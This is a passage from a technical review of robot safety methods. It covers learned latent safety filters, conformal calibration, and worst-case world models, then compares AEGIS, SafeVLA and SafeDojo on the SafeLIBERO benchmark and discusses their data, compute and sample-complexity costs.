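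This could easily have been missed by looking only at overall accuracy. A classifier using the colour images labelled 87% of frames correctly, mainly because most frames were safe. Its average accuracy over the safe and unsafe classes was only 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Kim and colleagues then trained a world model that received only colour images but had to predict the infrared ones too. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials without using the infrared camera, but the temperature at which it acted varied more, and it often acted earlier than necessary. The model had apparently learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, even though it could not measure the temperature.

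In another experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The colour camera could show a spill only once it had started. The colour-only model had predicted a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. A model that used a touch sensor on the gripper's finger made this mistake only once in 50 trials.

The fallback policy can also worsen the filter's observations. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes failures in which the policy moved part or all of the arm out of the camera's view, so the safety critic no longer had complete information about the robot.

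### What a conformal threshold guarantees

A designer can respond to unreliable predictions by setting a stricter threshold, and conformal calibration is a statistical method for choosing one. Suppose a filter gives each action a danger score, and the designer has 99 recorded hazardous actions that were not used in training. The designer sorts their scores and has the filter reject any action that scores at or above the fifth lowest. If a new hazardous action comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The filter accepts the action only if its score is among the lowest five, so the probability of accepting it is at most 5%.

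This works even for a poor score. Kim and colleagues calibrated both rice filters on 50 recorded spills, with a target of 12%. The colour-only filter had to refuse any action with a predicted spill probability above 2%, while the one with the touch sensor could allow up to 24%. With a full bottle, both filters let 14% of pours through, close to the target, so the colour-only filter was no less safe. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, its poorer information made it more cautious, and it allowed 18% of pours while the other filter allowed 60%.

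The bound limits the probability that the filter accepts an action, given that the action is hazardous. It does not limit the number of accidents, which also depends on how often the policy proposes hazardous actions. If a filter has a 5% chance of accepting each hazardous action, independently of the others, and the robot proposes 20 in a day, there is a 64% chance that the filter accepts at least one. Designers can instead calibrate on whole runs, using the most extreme score in each, so that the bound covers every step of a new run at once.

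The calibration data must also resemble what the robot encounters in use. Formally, the old and new examples must be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A new kitchen or a new policy that proposes different kinds of actions can break this condition. The 5% is an average over possible calibration sets, so a designer with an unlucky set of 99 hazards could end up with a higher rate.

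*When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes adjusting the calibration while the robot runs. Its filter compares each predicted latent state with the one it infers from the next image. It considers a wider range of possible states when the errors are large, and acts on the lowest safety value in that range. This can help in a new kitchen, but the filter can respond to errors only after it has measured them.

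### Preparing for the worst plausible outcome

The Skittles filter computes V by averaging over the model's predictions, which can hide a serious risk. Suppose a robot slides a fried egg off a spatula but can't tell whether the spatula is oily or dry. If the spatula is oily, the egg lands well and V is 0.6, but if the spatula is dry, the egg flips over and V is −0.4. When both are equally likely, the average is 0.1, so a filter with a threshold of zero accepts an action that fails half the time.

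*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) uses the worst plausible outcome instead of the average. During training, one network changes the world model's predictions to make failure more likely, while the fallback policy learns to stay safe despite these changes. Without limits, the changes could produce impossible events, and the filter would block almost every action. Seo and Bajcsy therefore require the altered prediction to stay close to the original and to resemble states in the recordings, and set both limits by conformal calibration.

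In a simulated car with random disturbances to its position, the averaging filter missed 34% of unsafe states. Seo and Bajcsy's filter missed 7% and wrongly rejected 2% of safe states. A simpler filter that used the worst of several random predictions missed only 2%, but rejected 16% of safe states. On a physical Franka arm, Seo and Bajcsy's method reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. Failures can remain because the worst outcome that is plausible under the model may be milder than what really happens.

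### The safe actions a filter has to refuse

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, developed a way to measure how much caution a latent state forces on a filter. They use recorded transitions, each consisting of a latent state and an action. A transition is a hazard if the robot fails during the action or while its fallback tries to recover, and safe otherwise. They group transitions with similar latent states and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard.

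Suppose the wheeled robot's world model includes the robot's speed but not the glass door ahead, which was open in some recordings and closed in others. The designer has 100 transitions in which the robot kept driving at its current speed.

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 40 | 0 |
| Medium speed | 30 | 2 |
| Fast | 10 | 18 |

Of the 80 safe transitions, 40 share a cell with a hazard, so the overlap is 50%. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard must reject every transition in the medium and fast cells, including the 40 safe ones.

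The same argument works for any set of recordings. The filter has to refuse every cell that contains a hazard, but it can accept all the others. The overlap is the share of safe transitions that fall in cells containing a hazard, so it is the smallest share of safe transitions that such a filter can refuse.

If the designer accepted the two hazards at medium speed, refusals would fall from 50% to 12.5%. A better option is an encoder that also represents whether the door is open. If 4 of the 30 safe medium-speed transitions happened with the door closed, and all the safe fast ones with it open, the overlap would be 4 out of 80, or 5%.

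The overlap depends on the size of the cells. If each transition had its own cell, the overlap would be zero for any encoder. The measure is therefore useful for comparing encoders with the same number of cells, but a single value means little by itself. A real filter can also make different decisions within a cell, so it may refuse fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests.

### Where to put the safety labels

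Mootz and colleagues used this measure to compare three ways of building a filter. In their simulation, a planner pushed a ball through a U-shaped maze containing a randomly placed block. The ball's position and speed were available directly, but the block appeared only in the camera images. When the filter rejected an action, the ball braked.

The first filter used the planner's latent state, which came from a world model trained without safety labels. The second used a world model that was also trained to predict the labels. The third used a separate encoder trained only on the labels, without changing the planner's world model. Each filter was calibrated to accept at most 2% of hazards.

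| Source of the filter's latent state | Overlap | Hazards accepted | Hazards caused by the block accepted | Safe actions refused | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's world model | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model trained with labels | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

The separate encoder did best on almost every measure. The planner also reached 72% of reachable goals without a filter, but 48% of all episodes ended in contact with a wall or the block, compared with about 7% with the separate encoder. The other two filters allowed fewer contacts, mainly because they often stopped the ball before it made much progress.

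The planner's world model kept almost no information about the block's position in its latent state. Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and hazardous in the other. The filter that used the planner's latent state never distinguished the two scenes, while the filter with a separate encoder did so in 86% of pairs. Training the world model with labels raised the first filter's rate only from zero to 10%. Methods like SafeDreamer may have the same problem, because they rely on cost predictions during training to keep safety information in the latent state.

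The planner's filter accepted 1.8% of all hazards, within the 2% limit, but 15.3% of those caused by the block. The overall rate stayed low because most hazards came from the walls, which the filter could avoid using the ball's position and speed. Since a filter can meet its overall limit and still accept many hazards of one kind, a designer who cares about a particular kind, such as contact with a person, should calibrate on it separately.

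The refusal rates depend on the classifiers as well as the latent states. A classifier that received the exact positions of the ball and block refused 26% of safe actions, more than the classifier with the separate encoder, even though it had all the relevant information. Mootz and colleagues tested only one simulated environment and one type of world model. They also calibrated the filters on random actions, so the 2% bound does not formally cover the planner's actions.

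### What the combination inherits

Learning lets a filter cover hazards that nobody can write down, but the filter still needs examples of them because it can prevent only failures its world model can predict, as Nakamura and colleagues state. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) finds that such filters can underestimate danger in unfamiliar scenes. A new constraint normally requires retraining, although *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user specify one with an image at run time.

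The combination also intervenes abruptly, like simple HJ filters. A control barrier function would intervene more smoothly, but it needs a value that changes gradually, and a learned margin tends to jump at the boundary between safe and failed states. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues prove in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) that a steeper margin can make V steeper in proportion. Their method, LatentCBF, learns a smoother value and completed tasks twice as often as earlier filters that switch to a fallback.

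The biggest drawback of a learned filter is losing the proof of safety. The theorem of Hsu and colleagues still applies, but only if the filter's monitor correctly judges when the fallback will work, and no one can check that by hand for a network that reads images. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey, describes latent filters as empirical safeguards without strict analytic guarantees. Going without a proof seems reasonable for preventing spills, where the alternative is often no filter at all. It is harder to accept for contact with a person, where engineers can at least write down a minimum distance and a speed limit. A robot could use a hand-written filter for those limits and a learned one for spills, as long as the hand-written filter makes the final decision.

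## All three methods tested on one robot policy

The results so far come from different robots, tasks and starting policies, so nobody can use them to rank the three methods. For example, ShieldVLA's tests compared a filter with two model-free methods but no model-based one. *SafeDojo* compares the AEGIS filter, the model-free method SafeVLA and its own model-based method on the same starting policy. This may be the only such comparison for vision-language-action models (VLAs). The paper presents SafeDojo as the first model-based safe reinforcement learning method for VLAs. If that is right, no earlier study could have compared all three kinds.

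### Sixteen tasks and two obstacle positions

Hu and colleagues built the SafeLIBERO benchmark because the arm rarely hits anything in the original LIBERO tasks. They took four tasks from each of four groups, called suites. In the Spatial suite, the robot moves a black bowl to a plate from four starting places. The Goal tasks differ mainly in their destination. In the Object suite, the robot puts a different grocery item into a basket in each task. Each Long task requires two placements in a row.

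Each scene also contains one obstacle, which *SafeHarness* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) lists as a moka pot, storage box, milk carton, wine bottle, mug or book. The obstacle stands close to the object the robot has to pick up at Level I, and farther away but on the arm's path at Level II. Sixteen tasks at two levels make 32 scenarios, and Hu and colleagues ran 50 random arrangements of each. The robot has 300 control steps (15 seconds) for most tasks and 550 for the Long ones.

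*SafeDojo* first fine-tuned OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA with seven billion parameters, on collision-free SafeLIBERO demonstrations. Every method started from the resulting policy. Training used only Level I, so Level II tests the policies on obstacle positions that were not in the training data. Level II also replaces one Goal task, putting the bowl in a drawer, with putting cream cheese in a bowl.

The team also tested three methods that learn from task reward alone: PPO, which is model-free, and WMPO and WoVR, which train in a world model. All single-task scores are multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 trials per task, or 800 per method at each level.

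Finally, the team ran every method on physical Franka arms, with ten trials on each of five tasks and a box in the robot's way each time. The tasks were to move a bowl to a plate, pick out an apple from several objects, put bread in a toaster, stack two blocks with one arm, and stack two blocks with two arms.

The table gives percentages of trials. The collision avoidance figures are averages of the paper's results for individual tasks, and the paper gives no such figures for the physical robots.

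| Method | Level I: task success | Level I: collision avoidance | Level I: safe success | Level II: task success | Level II: collision avoidance | Level II: safe success | Franka: task success | Franka: safe success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 52.1 | 63.9 | 39.0 | 52.1 | 70.6 | 43.4 | 20 | 10 |
| AEGIS (filter) | 32.4 | 81.5 | 28.5 | 33.1 | 88.5 | 30.5 | 18 | 16 |
| SafeVLA (model-free) | 54.3 | 71.3 | 45.0 | 56.5 | 75.9 | 49.5 | 40 | 36 |
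| SafeDojo (model-based) | 64.5 | 72.8 | 53.3 | 57.0 | 73.8 | 49.6 | 76 | 70 |
| PPO (model-free, reward only) | 54.1 | 61.4 | 39.9 | 52.1 | 70.4 | 43.3 | 36 | 14 |
| WMPO (model-based, reward only) | 60.6 | 64.4 | 44.9 | 55.8 | 68.3 | 46.1 | 52 | 18 |

### A ranking that depends on the measure

In simulation, AEGIS avoided collisions most often but completed the fewest tasks. In 53% of its Level I trials, the arm avoided collisions but did not finish the task, compared with 25% for the starting policy and about 20% for SafeDojo.

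A designer could combine the two measures by deciding how many completed tasks one collision cancels out. If it cancels out two, SafeDojo, which completes 64.5 tasks and has 27.25 collisions in 100 trials at Level I, scores 64.5 − 2 × 27.25 = 10. AEGIS scores 32.4 − 2 × 18.5 = −4.6, which is below the 0 that a switched-off robot would score. AEGIS scores higher than SafeDojo only if a collision cancels out more than 3.7 tasks, and at that point both scores are negative.

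With the same penalty per collision, AEGIS scores 10.1 at Level II, SafeVLA 8.3 and SafeDojo 4.5. AEGIS has the highest score for any penalty between about 1.9 and 2.9 tasks. Above 2.9, switching the robot off would again be better. If a collision could injure someone, none of these systems is good enough, since even AEGIS at Level II hit the obstacle in 11.5% of trials.

*SafeDojo* also records how long the contacts last. At Level I, SafeDojo and AEGIS both averaged about 11 steps of contact per trial, compared with 16 for SafeVLA and 18 for the starting policy. AEGIS had fewer collisions than SafeDojo, but they lasted longer, about 59 steps compared with 39. At Level II, AEGIS averaged 5 steps of contact per trial, compared with 11 for SafeDojo and 13 for SafeVLA.

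Rankings by task success and by safety also differ on other benchmarks. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) tested nine policies on RoboCasa-365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 had the highest task success but ranked sixth for safety.

### Where SafeDojo's lead comes from

At Level I, SafeDojo's safe success rate was about 8 points higher than SafeVLA's, almost entirely because it completed more tasks. Both policies avoided the obstacle in about 83% of the trials in which they completed the task, compared with 75% for the starting policy and 88% for AEGIS. Over all trials, SafeDojo avoided collisions 1.5 points more often than SafeVLA, a difference that could easily be chance. At Level II, SafeVLA avoided them 2.1 points more often, which could also be chance. The simulated results therefore do not show that learning in a world model prevents more collisions than learning by direct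 trial and error.

Part of SafeDojo's improvement over the starting policy comes from ordinary task learning. WMPO, which has no safety cost, raised safe success at Level I from 39.0% to 44.9%, about two-fifths of SafeDojo's improvement. WMPO completed more tasks, but the share of completed trials that were free of collisions did not rise, at 74%. Two-fifths is only an approximate estimate of the part due to task learning, because WMPO differs from SafeDojo in more than its lack of a safety cost.

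On the physical arms, training for safety made a much bigger difference. WoVR completed the task in 66% of trials, not far below SafeDojo's 76%, but completed it safely in only 22%. About a third of the trials completed by WoVR and WMPO were free of collisions, compared with about nine in ten for SafeDojo, SafeVLA and AEGIS, though the AEGIS figure comes from only nine completed trials. The three safety methods seem to make a completed task about equally safe, and they differ mainly in how many tasks the robot completes.

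### How certain the lead is

The 95% interval for SafeDojo's Level I lead over SafeVLA is about 3 to 13 points, counting only chance variation across the 800 trials per method. SafeDojo's safe success rate was higher than SafeVLA's on ten of the 16 tasks, by up to 34 points, and lower on six, by up to 14. If the 16 tasks are treated as a sample of similar tasks, these differences widen the interval to about 1 to 16 points. Neither interval accounts for variation between training runs, which the paper's tables do not report.

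At Level II, SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA is one trial in 800. On the physical arms, it is 34 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 16 to 52. SafeDojo was ahead on all five physical tasks, so its lead there is unlikely to be due to chance, although ten trials per task give only a rough estimate of each rate.

How the team trained the policies may matter more than chance. SafeDojo and WMPO trained a separate policy for each task, whereas WoVR trained one for each suite of four tasks. The paper does not state which approach SafeVLA used, but it mentions a "SafeVLA Spatial checkpoint", which suggests one policy per suite. A policy trained on one task does not have to stay good at three others. All the trained policies had the same number of updates, and if the team counted these per policy, SafeDojo had four times as many per suite as a method with one policy per suite. WoVR's safe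 success at Level I was 37.6%, below that of the starting policy, while WMPO's was 44.9%. These results would fit an advantage for single-task policies, though WoVR and WMPO differ in other ways too.

The team compared starting values of SafeDojo's Lagrange multiplier on a Spatial task that also counts towards the Level I score. Without that task, SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA falls only from 8.3 to 7.5 points. But the chosen value may also suit the other tasks, and the paper reports no similar search for SafeVLA. The team also had more reason to tune SafeDojo, its own method, than the baselines. The Level I lead is probably real for these tasks, but a fairer test could easily make it smaller.

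### Why AEGIS did better in its own paper

The AEGIS result conflicts with that of Hu and colleagues, who introduced the filter and found that it raised π0.5's task success by about 10 points. In *SafeDojo*, AEGIS lowered the starting policy's task success from 52.1% to about 33%. Hu and colleagues tested OpenVLA-OFT only without the filter, so they have no directly comparable result.

Park and colleagues found a similar improvement with π0.5. Their stand-in for AEGIS, which had exact obstacle positions, raised task success from 56% to 70%, averaged over both levels. A mistake in Hu and colleagues' tests therefore probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

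The starting policies collided at different rates. π0.5 hit the obstacle in 83% of Hu and colleagues' trials, and many of those collisions made the task fail, so the filter could turn many failures into successes. The *SafeDojo* policy had already learned from collision-free demonstrations in scenes with obstacles, and it hit the obstacle in only 36% of Level I trials.

In one task, for example, the robot has to pick up a bowl from between a ramekin and a plate, with the obstacle in its path. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) lists results for π0.5 on this task, apparently taken from Hu and colleagues' tests in which the arm could move the gripper but not rotate it. Without a filter, π0.5 collided in every trial and completed the task in 58% of them. With AEGIS, it completed the task in 88%. The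 *SafeDojo* policy collided in 22% of trials and completed the task in 74%, but with AEGIS it completed the task in 22%.

The lower collision rate left the filter fewer collisions to prevent, but it doesn't explain why task success fell so much. When the robot had to put milk in the basket at Level II, the starting policy completed the task in 66% of trials and hit the obstacle in only 4%. AEGIS prevented those few collisions but reduced task success to 8%, so it must have changed many movements that would have been harmless.

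AEGIS may have misidentified the obstacle, since milk cartons are among the obstacles in SafeLIBERO. If its vision-language model classified the target carton as the obstacle, the filter would have kept the gripper away from it. This is a guess, but another result suggests that the filter sometimes kept the gripper away from the wrong object. When the robot had to put orange juice in the basket at Level I, AEGIS increased collisions from 36% to 60% of trials and reduced task success from 30% to 2%.

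Tests with exact positions support the idea that perception is part of the problem. On the Long tasks, AEGIS lowered π0.5's task success by 8 points in Hu and colleagues' tests. Park and colleagues' stand-in, which used exact positions, left it almost unchanged, at 54% compared with 53% without a filter. The two filters also differ in other ways, so perception may not explain the whole difference.

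Another possible cause is that OpenVLA-OFT recovers less well when a filter pushes the arm off course. English and colleagues argue that correcting one action at a time lets such disturbances build up on long tasks. Their method checks ten planned actions together while π0.5 is still generating them, so the VLA can adjust the rest of its plan. It completed 77% of the Long trials, and AEGIS completed 44%. However, it used exact obstacle positions from the simulator, so better perception could explain some of the gain.

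Xu and colleagues check the whole route before the arm moves. The language model GPT-6 Astra plans the route, and a separate check rejects any route that crosses the obstacle. With this system, the robot completed 81.2% of SafeLIBERO trials and avoided collisions in 91.9%. This suggests that a robot can avoid the obstacle without failing so many tasks, although it does not test how OpenVLA-OFT responds to AEGIS.

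The settings explain little of the conflict. In *SafeDojo*, AEGIS seems to have been limited to 500 steps on the Long tasks, because on two of them it never succeeded and its trials averaged exactly 500 steps. SafeVLA averaged 584 steps on one of these tasks, so its limit must have been longer. AEGIS probably succeeded less often because of its shorter limit, but this does not affect the other three suites, where its average safe success at Level I was 34.3%, below the starting policy's 40.7% and SafeDojo's 59.7%.

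The rules for counting collisions also differ. According to Xu and colleagues, SafeLIBERO's official evaluator counts a collision when the obstacle moves by more than 1 mm, whereas *SafeDojo* counts contact, so a light brush might count only in *SafeDojo*. This makes the two papers' collision rates hard to compare but does not affect task success.

The most likely explanation is that AEGIS had fewer collisions to prevent and interfered too often with a policy that was already fairly careful. The comparison is good evidence that this version of AEGIS suits this policy badly, but weak evidence about filters in general. *WBAG* (Zhen, Jo and colleagues, 2026) used a filter that protects the whole arm and any object it is holding. With π0.5, the filter reached 59.4% safe success on SafeLIBERO, even though the paper counted disturbances to every object that was not part of the task. That is higher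 than SafeDojo's rate at either level, but it comes from a different starting policy. A fairer test would give AEGIS exact obstacle positions on the OpenVLA-OFT policy, and also add it to the trained SafeDojo policy, to see whether it can prevent the remaining collisions without stopping the robot.

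## What each method costs in data, computing and engineering

SafeDojo's policies completed more tasks safely than the filtered policy did, but optimising them took 32 graphics processors, while AEGIS needed no training. Success and collision rates don't measure the resources a method uses. Researchers often summarise these as "sample efficiency", but the term combines several different quantities. LAMBDA, for example, used fewer steps in its simulated environment by training on far more predicted steps.

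### Six separate costs

Steps on a real robot are usually the hardest data to collect. They can't go faster than real time, they wear out the hardware, and someone has to put the objects back after each trial. Once someone has built a simulator, collecting steps in it takes only computing time. A safety critic also needs labelled failures, because it can't learn what an accident looks like from accident-free recordings, however many there are.

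A team uses training compute once per policy, but any delay per action recurs at every control step. The last of the six, and the hardest to quantify, is engineering work, such as writing down equations of motion, calibrating cameras and deciding what counts as a violation.

The table shows the data, computing and engineering required by four systems that work from camera images. It excludes what was needed to produce the policy each system starts from. A question mark means the figure is missing.

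| Cost | AEGIS | Latent filter for Skittles | SafeVLA | SafeDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Hu and colleagues | Nakamura and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | *SafeDojo* |
| Real-robot data | None | 1,300 trajectories | None | 50 demonstrations per task, for physical arms only |
| Simulator data | None | None | 15 to 25 million steps per task | 1,500 trajectories per four tasks |
| Labelled failures | None | Spills, marked by hand in 2.5 hours | Violations, counted by the simulator | 750 collision trajectories, labelled by the simulator |
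| Training processors | None | ? | 8 H100s | 8 A800s for the world model, 32 for the policy |
| Extra work per action | 0.36 ms for each correction | One prediction and one check, 15 times a second | None | None |
| Engineering | Calibrated depth cameras, object detector, barrier function | Staged spills, safety threshold | Simulated homes, rules for counting violations | Simulator that detects contact, two scoring networks |

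In their overview, Schoellig and colleagues describe a similar trade-off between knowledge and data. Model-free reinforcement learning requires little knowledge beyond a reward function and a definition of the states and actions, but it needs a lot of data. Model-based reinforcement learning requires the same knowledge and typically fewer samples. Bayesian optimisation, at the other extreme, tunes a few settings of a controller that an engineer has already designed. It needs only a few runs, which can take place directly on the hardware.

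SafeVLA trains in a simulator, for which people had to supply the physics of the simulated homes and the rules for recognising accidents. It needs less prior knowledge than AEGIS only if that knowledge is not counted.

### Why a model can need fewer samples

For the wheeled robot in the empty hall, the only unknown is how quickly the brakes can slow it. Suppose one braking run measures this deceleration with a typical error of 0.1 m/s². The average of 25 runs has an error of about 0.02 m/s², which is enough to predict the stopping distance from 2 m/s to within about 1 cm. The highest safe speed at every distance from the wall can be calculated from the same measured deceleration.

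A method that learns values directly, without an equation linking distance to speed, has to learn a separate value for each state. With 50 distances and 50 speeds there are 2,500 values, and ten visits to each would take 25,000 steps. A neural network would need fewer steps because it can interpolate between states, but it would still have to learn from experience how distance and speed are related.

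A model can also learn more from a recorded step than a value learner can, because the step contains data on where everything moved but often a reward of zero. The model remains valid when the designer changes the reward or the cost budget, whereas the learned values have to change.

Much of this advantage depends on the world having a simple structure. If every floor tile gripped the wheels differently at every speed, the model would need a separate estimate for each state and action, as the table of values does.

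Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, review what theorists know about this unstructured case. When the learner can query a simulator and has no safety constraint, both kinds of method can find a nearly optimal policy with about

SA / ( (1 − γ)³ε² )

samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. S is the number of states, A the number of actions, and ε how far the policy's total reward may fall short of the best possible. No method can do substantially better in the worst case, so a model gives no advantage there.

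Learning a model is no disadvantage either, which is more surprising because a full model of the patchwork floor has a probability for every possible next state after every state and action. With S states and A actions, that is S²A numbers, and the best earlier bound on the data needed by a model-based method with constraints grew with S²A. Vaswani and colleagues reduced this to SA. Their proof requires the model to be accurate only in the total rewards and costs it predicts for the relevant policies, not in every probability.

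With plentiful data, the comparison can reverse, as it did in Shmueli and Shperberg's StarCraft tests. More data does not remove an error that comes from the form of the model. For example, if the designer wrongly assumes that braking power is the same everywhere, the robot's model will be about as wrong after a thousand recordings as after a hundred.

### Nearly meeting a budget and meeting it exactly

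Vaswani and colleagues' main results are for constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs). Their algorithm uses a simulator that can sample a next state for any state and action. It draws the same number of samples for every state-action pair, estimates the transition probabilities from them, and solves the estimated problem with a Lagrange multiplier.

They write the constraint as a safety reward whose total must reach a required level, which amounts to keeping a cost under budget. Under *relaxed feasibility*, the final policy may miss the required level by up to ε. Under *strict feasibility*, it may not miss it at all. In both cases its task reward must come within ε of the best that any policy meeting the constraint can earn. The numbers of samples are about

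relaxed: SA / ( (1 − γ)³ε² )

strict: SA / ( (1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ² )

where ζ, the Slater constant, is the amount by which the safest possible policy exceeds the required level. The relaxed bound is the same as the one without any constraint. The strict bound is larger by a factor of 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²).

Suppose a robot earns one safety point for every step in which it touches nothing, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and the safest policy never touches anything. That policy earns the highest possible discounted total, 100. If the designer requires 90, the safety margin ζ is 10, and meeting the requirement exactly takes 1/(0.01² × 10²) = 100 times as many samples as nearly meeting it. The factor falls to 4 if the requirement is 50 and rises to 10,000 if it is 99.

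The extra samples are needed for accuracy. An algorithm that must never miss the safety requirement has to aim slightly above it to allow for errors in its estimates. In the worst case, each point of safety added this way can reduce task reward by 1/((1 − γ)ζ) points, which is 10 when γ is 0.99 and ζ is 10. To lose no more reward than before, the algorithm has to estimate safety ten times as accurately, which takes 100 times as many samples because errors shrink with the square root of the number of samples. Vaswani and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so in the worst case no algorithm, with or without a model, can avoid needing these extra samples.

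If the designer requires all 100 points, ζ is zero and the strict bound becomes infinite, so sampling alone cannot prove that the robot will never enter the failure set.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) extends the comparison to robots that run indefinitely and are judged by their average reward per step. Under a condition on the variance of the rewards, its upper bound on the samples needed for strict feasibility is 1/ζ² times its bound for relaxed feasibility, where ζ is the margin per step by which the safest policy exceeds the requirement. If ζ is 0.1, the factor is again 100.

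These ratios are more useful than the absolute numbers. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the relaxed bound is a million samples for each state-action pair, ignoring constant factors, and a vision-language-action model (VLA) has too many possible camera images to count. The bounds therefore can't be used to predict how many samples a VLA needs. They do suggest that a team needs many more samples to meet a hard limit on average cost than to meet it approximately, especially if the limit is close to the lowest average cost the robot can achieve.

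### Small robots with known equations

*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) provides a simulated benchmark for comparing methods from control engineering with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. One task is to balance a pole on a moving cart. Another is to fly a quadrotor, which can move only in a vertical plane, around a circle with a radius of 1 m.

Yuan and colleagues' learning-based controller, GP-MPC, plans ahead with equations of motion. They deliberately overestimated the robot's physical parameters in those equations by 150%. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty, learns the difference between the equations' predictions and the robot's actual motion. The controller stays further from the limits where the uncertainty is large. They compared it with two model-free algorithms, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), which had no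 equations.

Before any training, GP-MPC performed as well as the model-free algorithms did after about 1,000 seconds of simulated experience. It reached its best performance with at most a tenth of the data they used. With far more data, PPO and SAC performed about as well as GP-MPC on the cart-pole, as did PPO on the quadrotor.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the gap largely to the equations GP-MPC started with. Their result is therefore better evidence for starting with an engineer's rough model than for learning one from scratch. They did not search for each algorithm's best settings, and they note that larger batches made PPO more stable.

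Yuan and colleagues also measured the share of time each method spent outside its limits on the cart-pole. A control barrier function filter that started from the same wrong equations needed far less data to minimise violations than a filter that ran on top of PPO and learned its constraints without a model. After training, the two filters and GP-MPC did about equally well. Both filters correct actions at run time, so the difference in data needs seems to come from the equations rather than from filtering itself.

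Collecting a thousand seconds of data on a real quadrotor takes about 17 minutes, which is a long time if it keeps crashing. The simulator ran 10 to 20 times faster than real time on a laptop processor, so it needs only 50 to 100 seconds to generate the same amount. Using nine-tenths less data therefore saves only 45 to 90 seconds in simulation.

GP-MPC also needs more computation while it runs. Yuan and colleagues kept this manageable by having it choose actions less often, which they suspect made it more sensitive to noise in its commands.

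### Computing for large policies

A method needs much more computing when its model has to predict video. *SafeDojo* uses a world model with 14 billion parameters to train a vision-language-action model (VLA) with 7 billion. The networks that evaluate the predictions are much smaller. The success classifier has 86 million parameters and the safety head has 1 million, and each needs only one processor for training.

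Fine-tuning the world model took 5,000 steps on eight A800 processors. Policy optimisation used 32 A800s with 80 GB of memory each. Standard training stores about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimiser's running averages. The VLA alone therefore needs about 112 GB, more than one processor can hold.

Practice inside the model is also slow. The policy makes 16 attempts from each starting image, and each attempt lasts 240 steps, with eight steps per call to the world model. That takes 480 calls and generates 3,840 video frames. On the Long tasks, where attempts last 512 steps, it takes 1,024 calls. The four tasks in a suite share a world model, but each has its own policy, so the 16 tasks required four world models and 16 rounds of policy training.

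SafeVLA's original training used only eight processors, but they were H100s, which are faster than A800s, so the processor counts overstate the difference in computing. The two computing figures are also for different robots and policies. SafeVLA's 15 million steps per task trained a mobile robot to navigate whole houses, while SafeDojo's 1,500 trajectories show an arm on a table, and none needs to be longer than 550 steps.

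The rerun of SafeVLA on the table-top tasks allows a fairer, though rough, comparison of data use. *SafeDojo* reports 4,282 unsafe trajectories in the training of one SafeVLA checkpoint for the Spatial suite. In Spatial test trials, the starting policy hit the obstacle about half the time, and the trained SafeVLA policy hit it about 40% of the time. If collision rates were similar during training, the run took roughly 8,500 to 10,500 trajectories, about six or seven times as many as SafeDojo used.

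That ratio is smaller than the tenfold difference on the cart-pole, even though SafeDojo's world model started from a pretrained large video model. The figures leave out the data and computing used to train that video model and the original VLA. This is reasonable for anyone deciding what to do next, because most teams can download such models, but the figures don't show that a world model can learn all this from 1,500 recordings alone.

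WoVR outperformed direct reinforcement learning when both had the same number of trajectories, which supports the broader claim that a learned model makes better use of limited data. However, Jiang and colleagues did not test whether direct reinforcement learning would catch up if given more trajectories, which a simulator could have supplied.

### Calibration and delay for a filter

AEGIS needs no training, but it does need accurate perception. *SafeDojo* argues that filters based on control barrier functions require precise geometric modelling and camera calibration, which it calls impractical for VLAs in open-ended surroundings. The paper is promoting a competing method, and Hu and colleagues did run their filter on a physical arm, but making perception accurate enough still takes engineering work.

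The filter needs each camera's exact position and direction to turn a pixel into a point in space. If a camera is turned by one degree from its recorded direction, an object 1 m away appears about 1.7 cm from its true position. The arm could then hit a wine glass that the filter calculates it will miss by 1 cm. Someone has to measure each camera's position and direction when installing the robot, and again whenever something knocks the camera. This is a small job in a factory with fixed cameras, but a mobile robot in a home could need it repeatedly.

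When a safety filter runs on a vision-language-action model (VLA), calculating the corrected action is rarely the bottleneck, and most of the delay probably comes from perception. The predictive filters that Yin and colleagues measured needed between 1.0 and 2.6 million operations per control step. A network with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion operations to process a single token, one of the hundreds of small pieces into which it divides its images and instruction.

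On a small robot with a cheap processor, the time needed to correct an action can matter. At 100 million operations per second, the most computationally demanding of those predictive filters would take 26 milliseconds per action and could check fewer than 40 actions a second. Yin and colleagues' learned filters needed 21,000 to 60,000 operations, or at most 0.6 milliseconds. They also perform a fixed number of calculations, whereas a conventional solver may take longer in some states than in others. However, the designer must first train the learned filter with reinforcement learning.

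### Robot time or computing time

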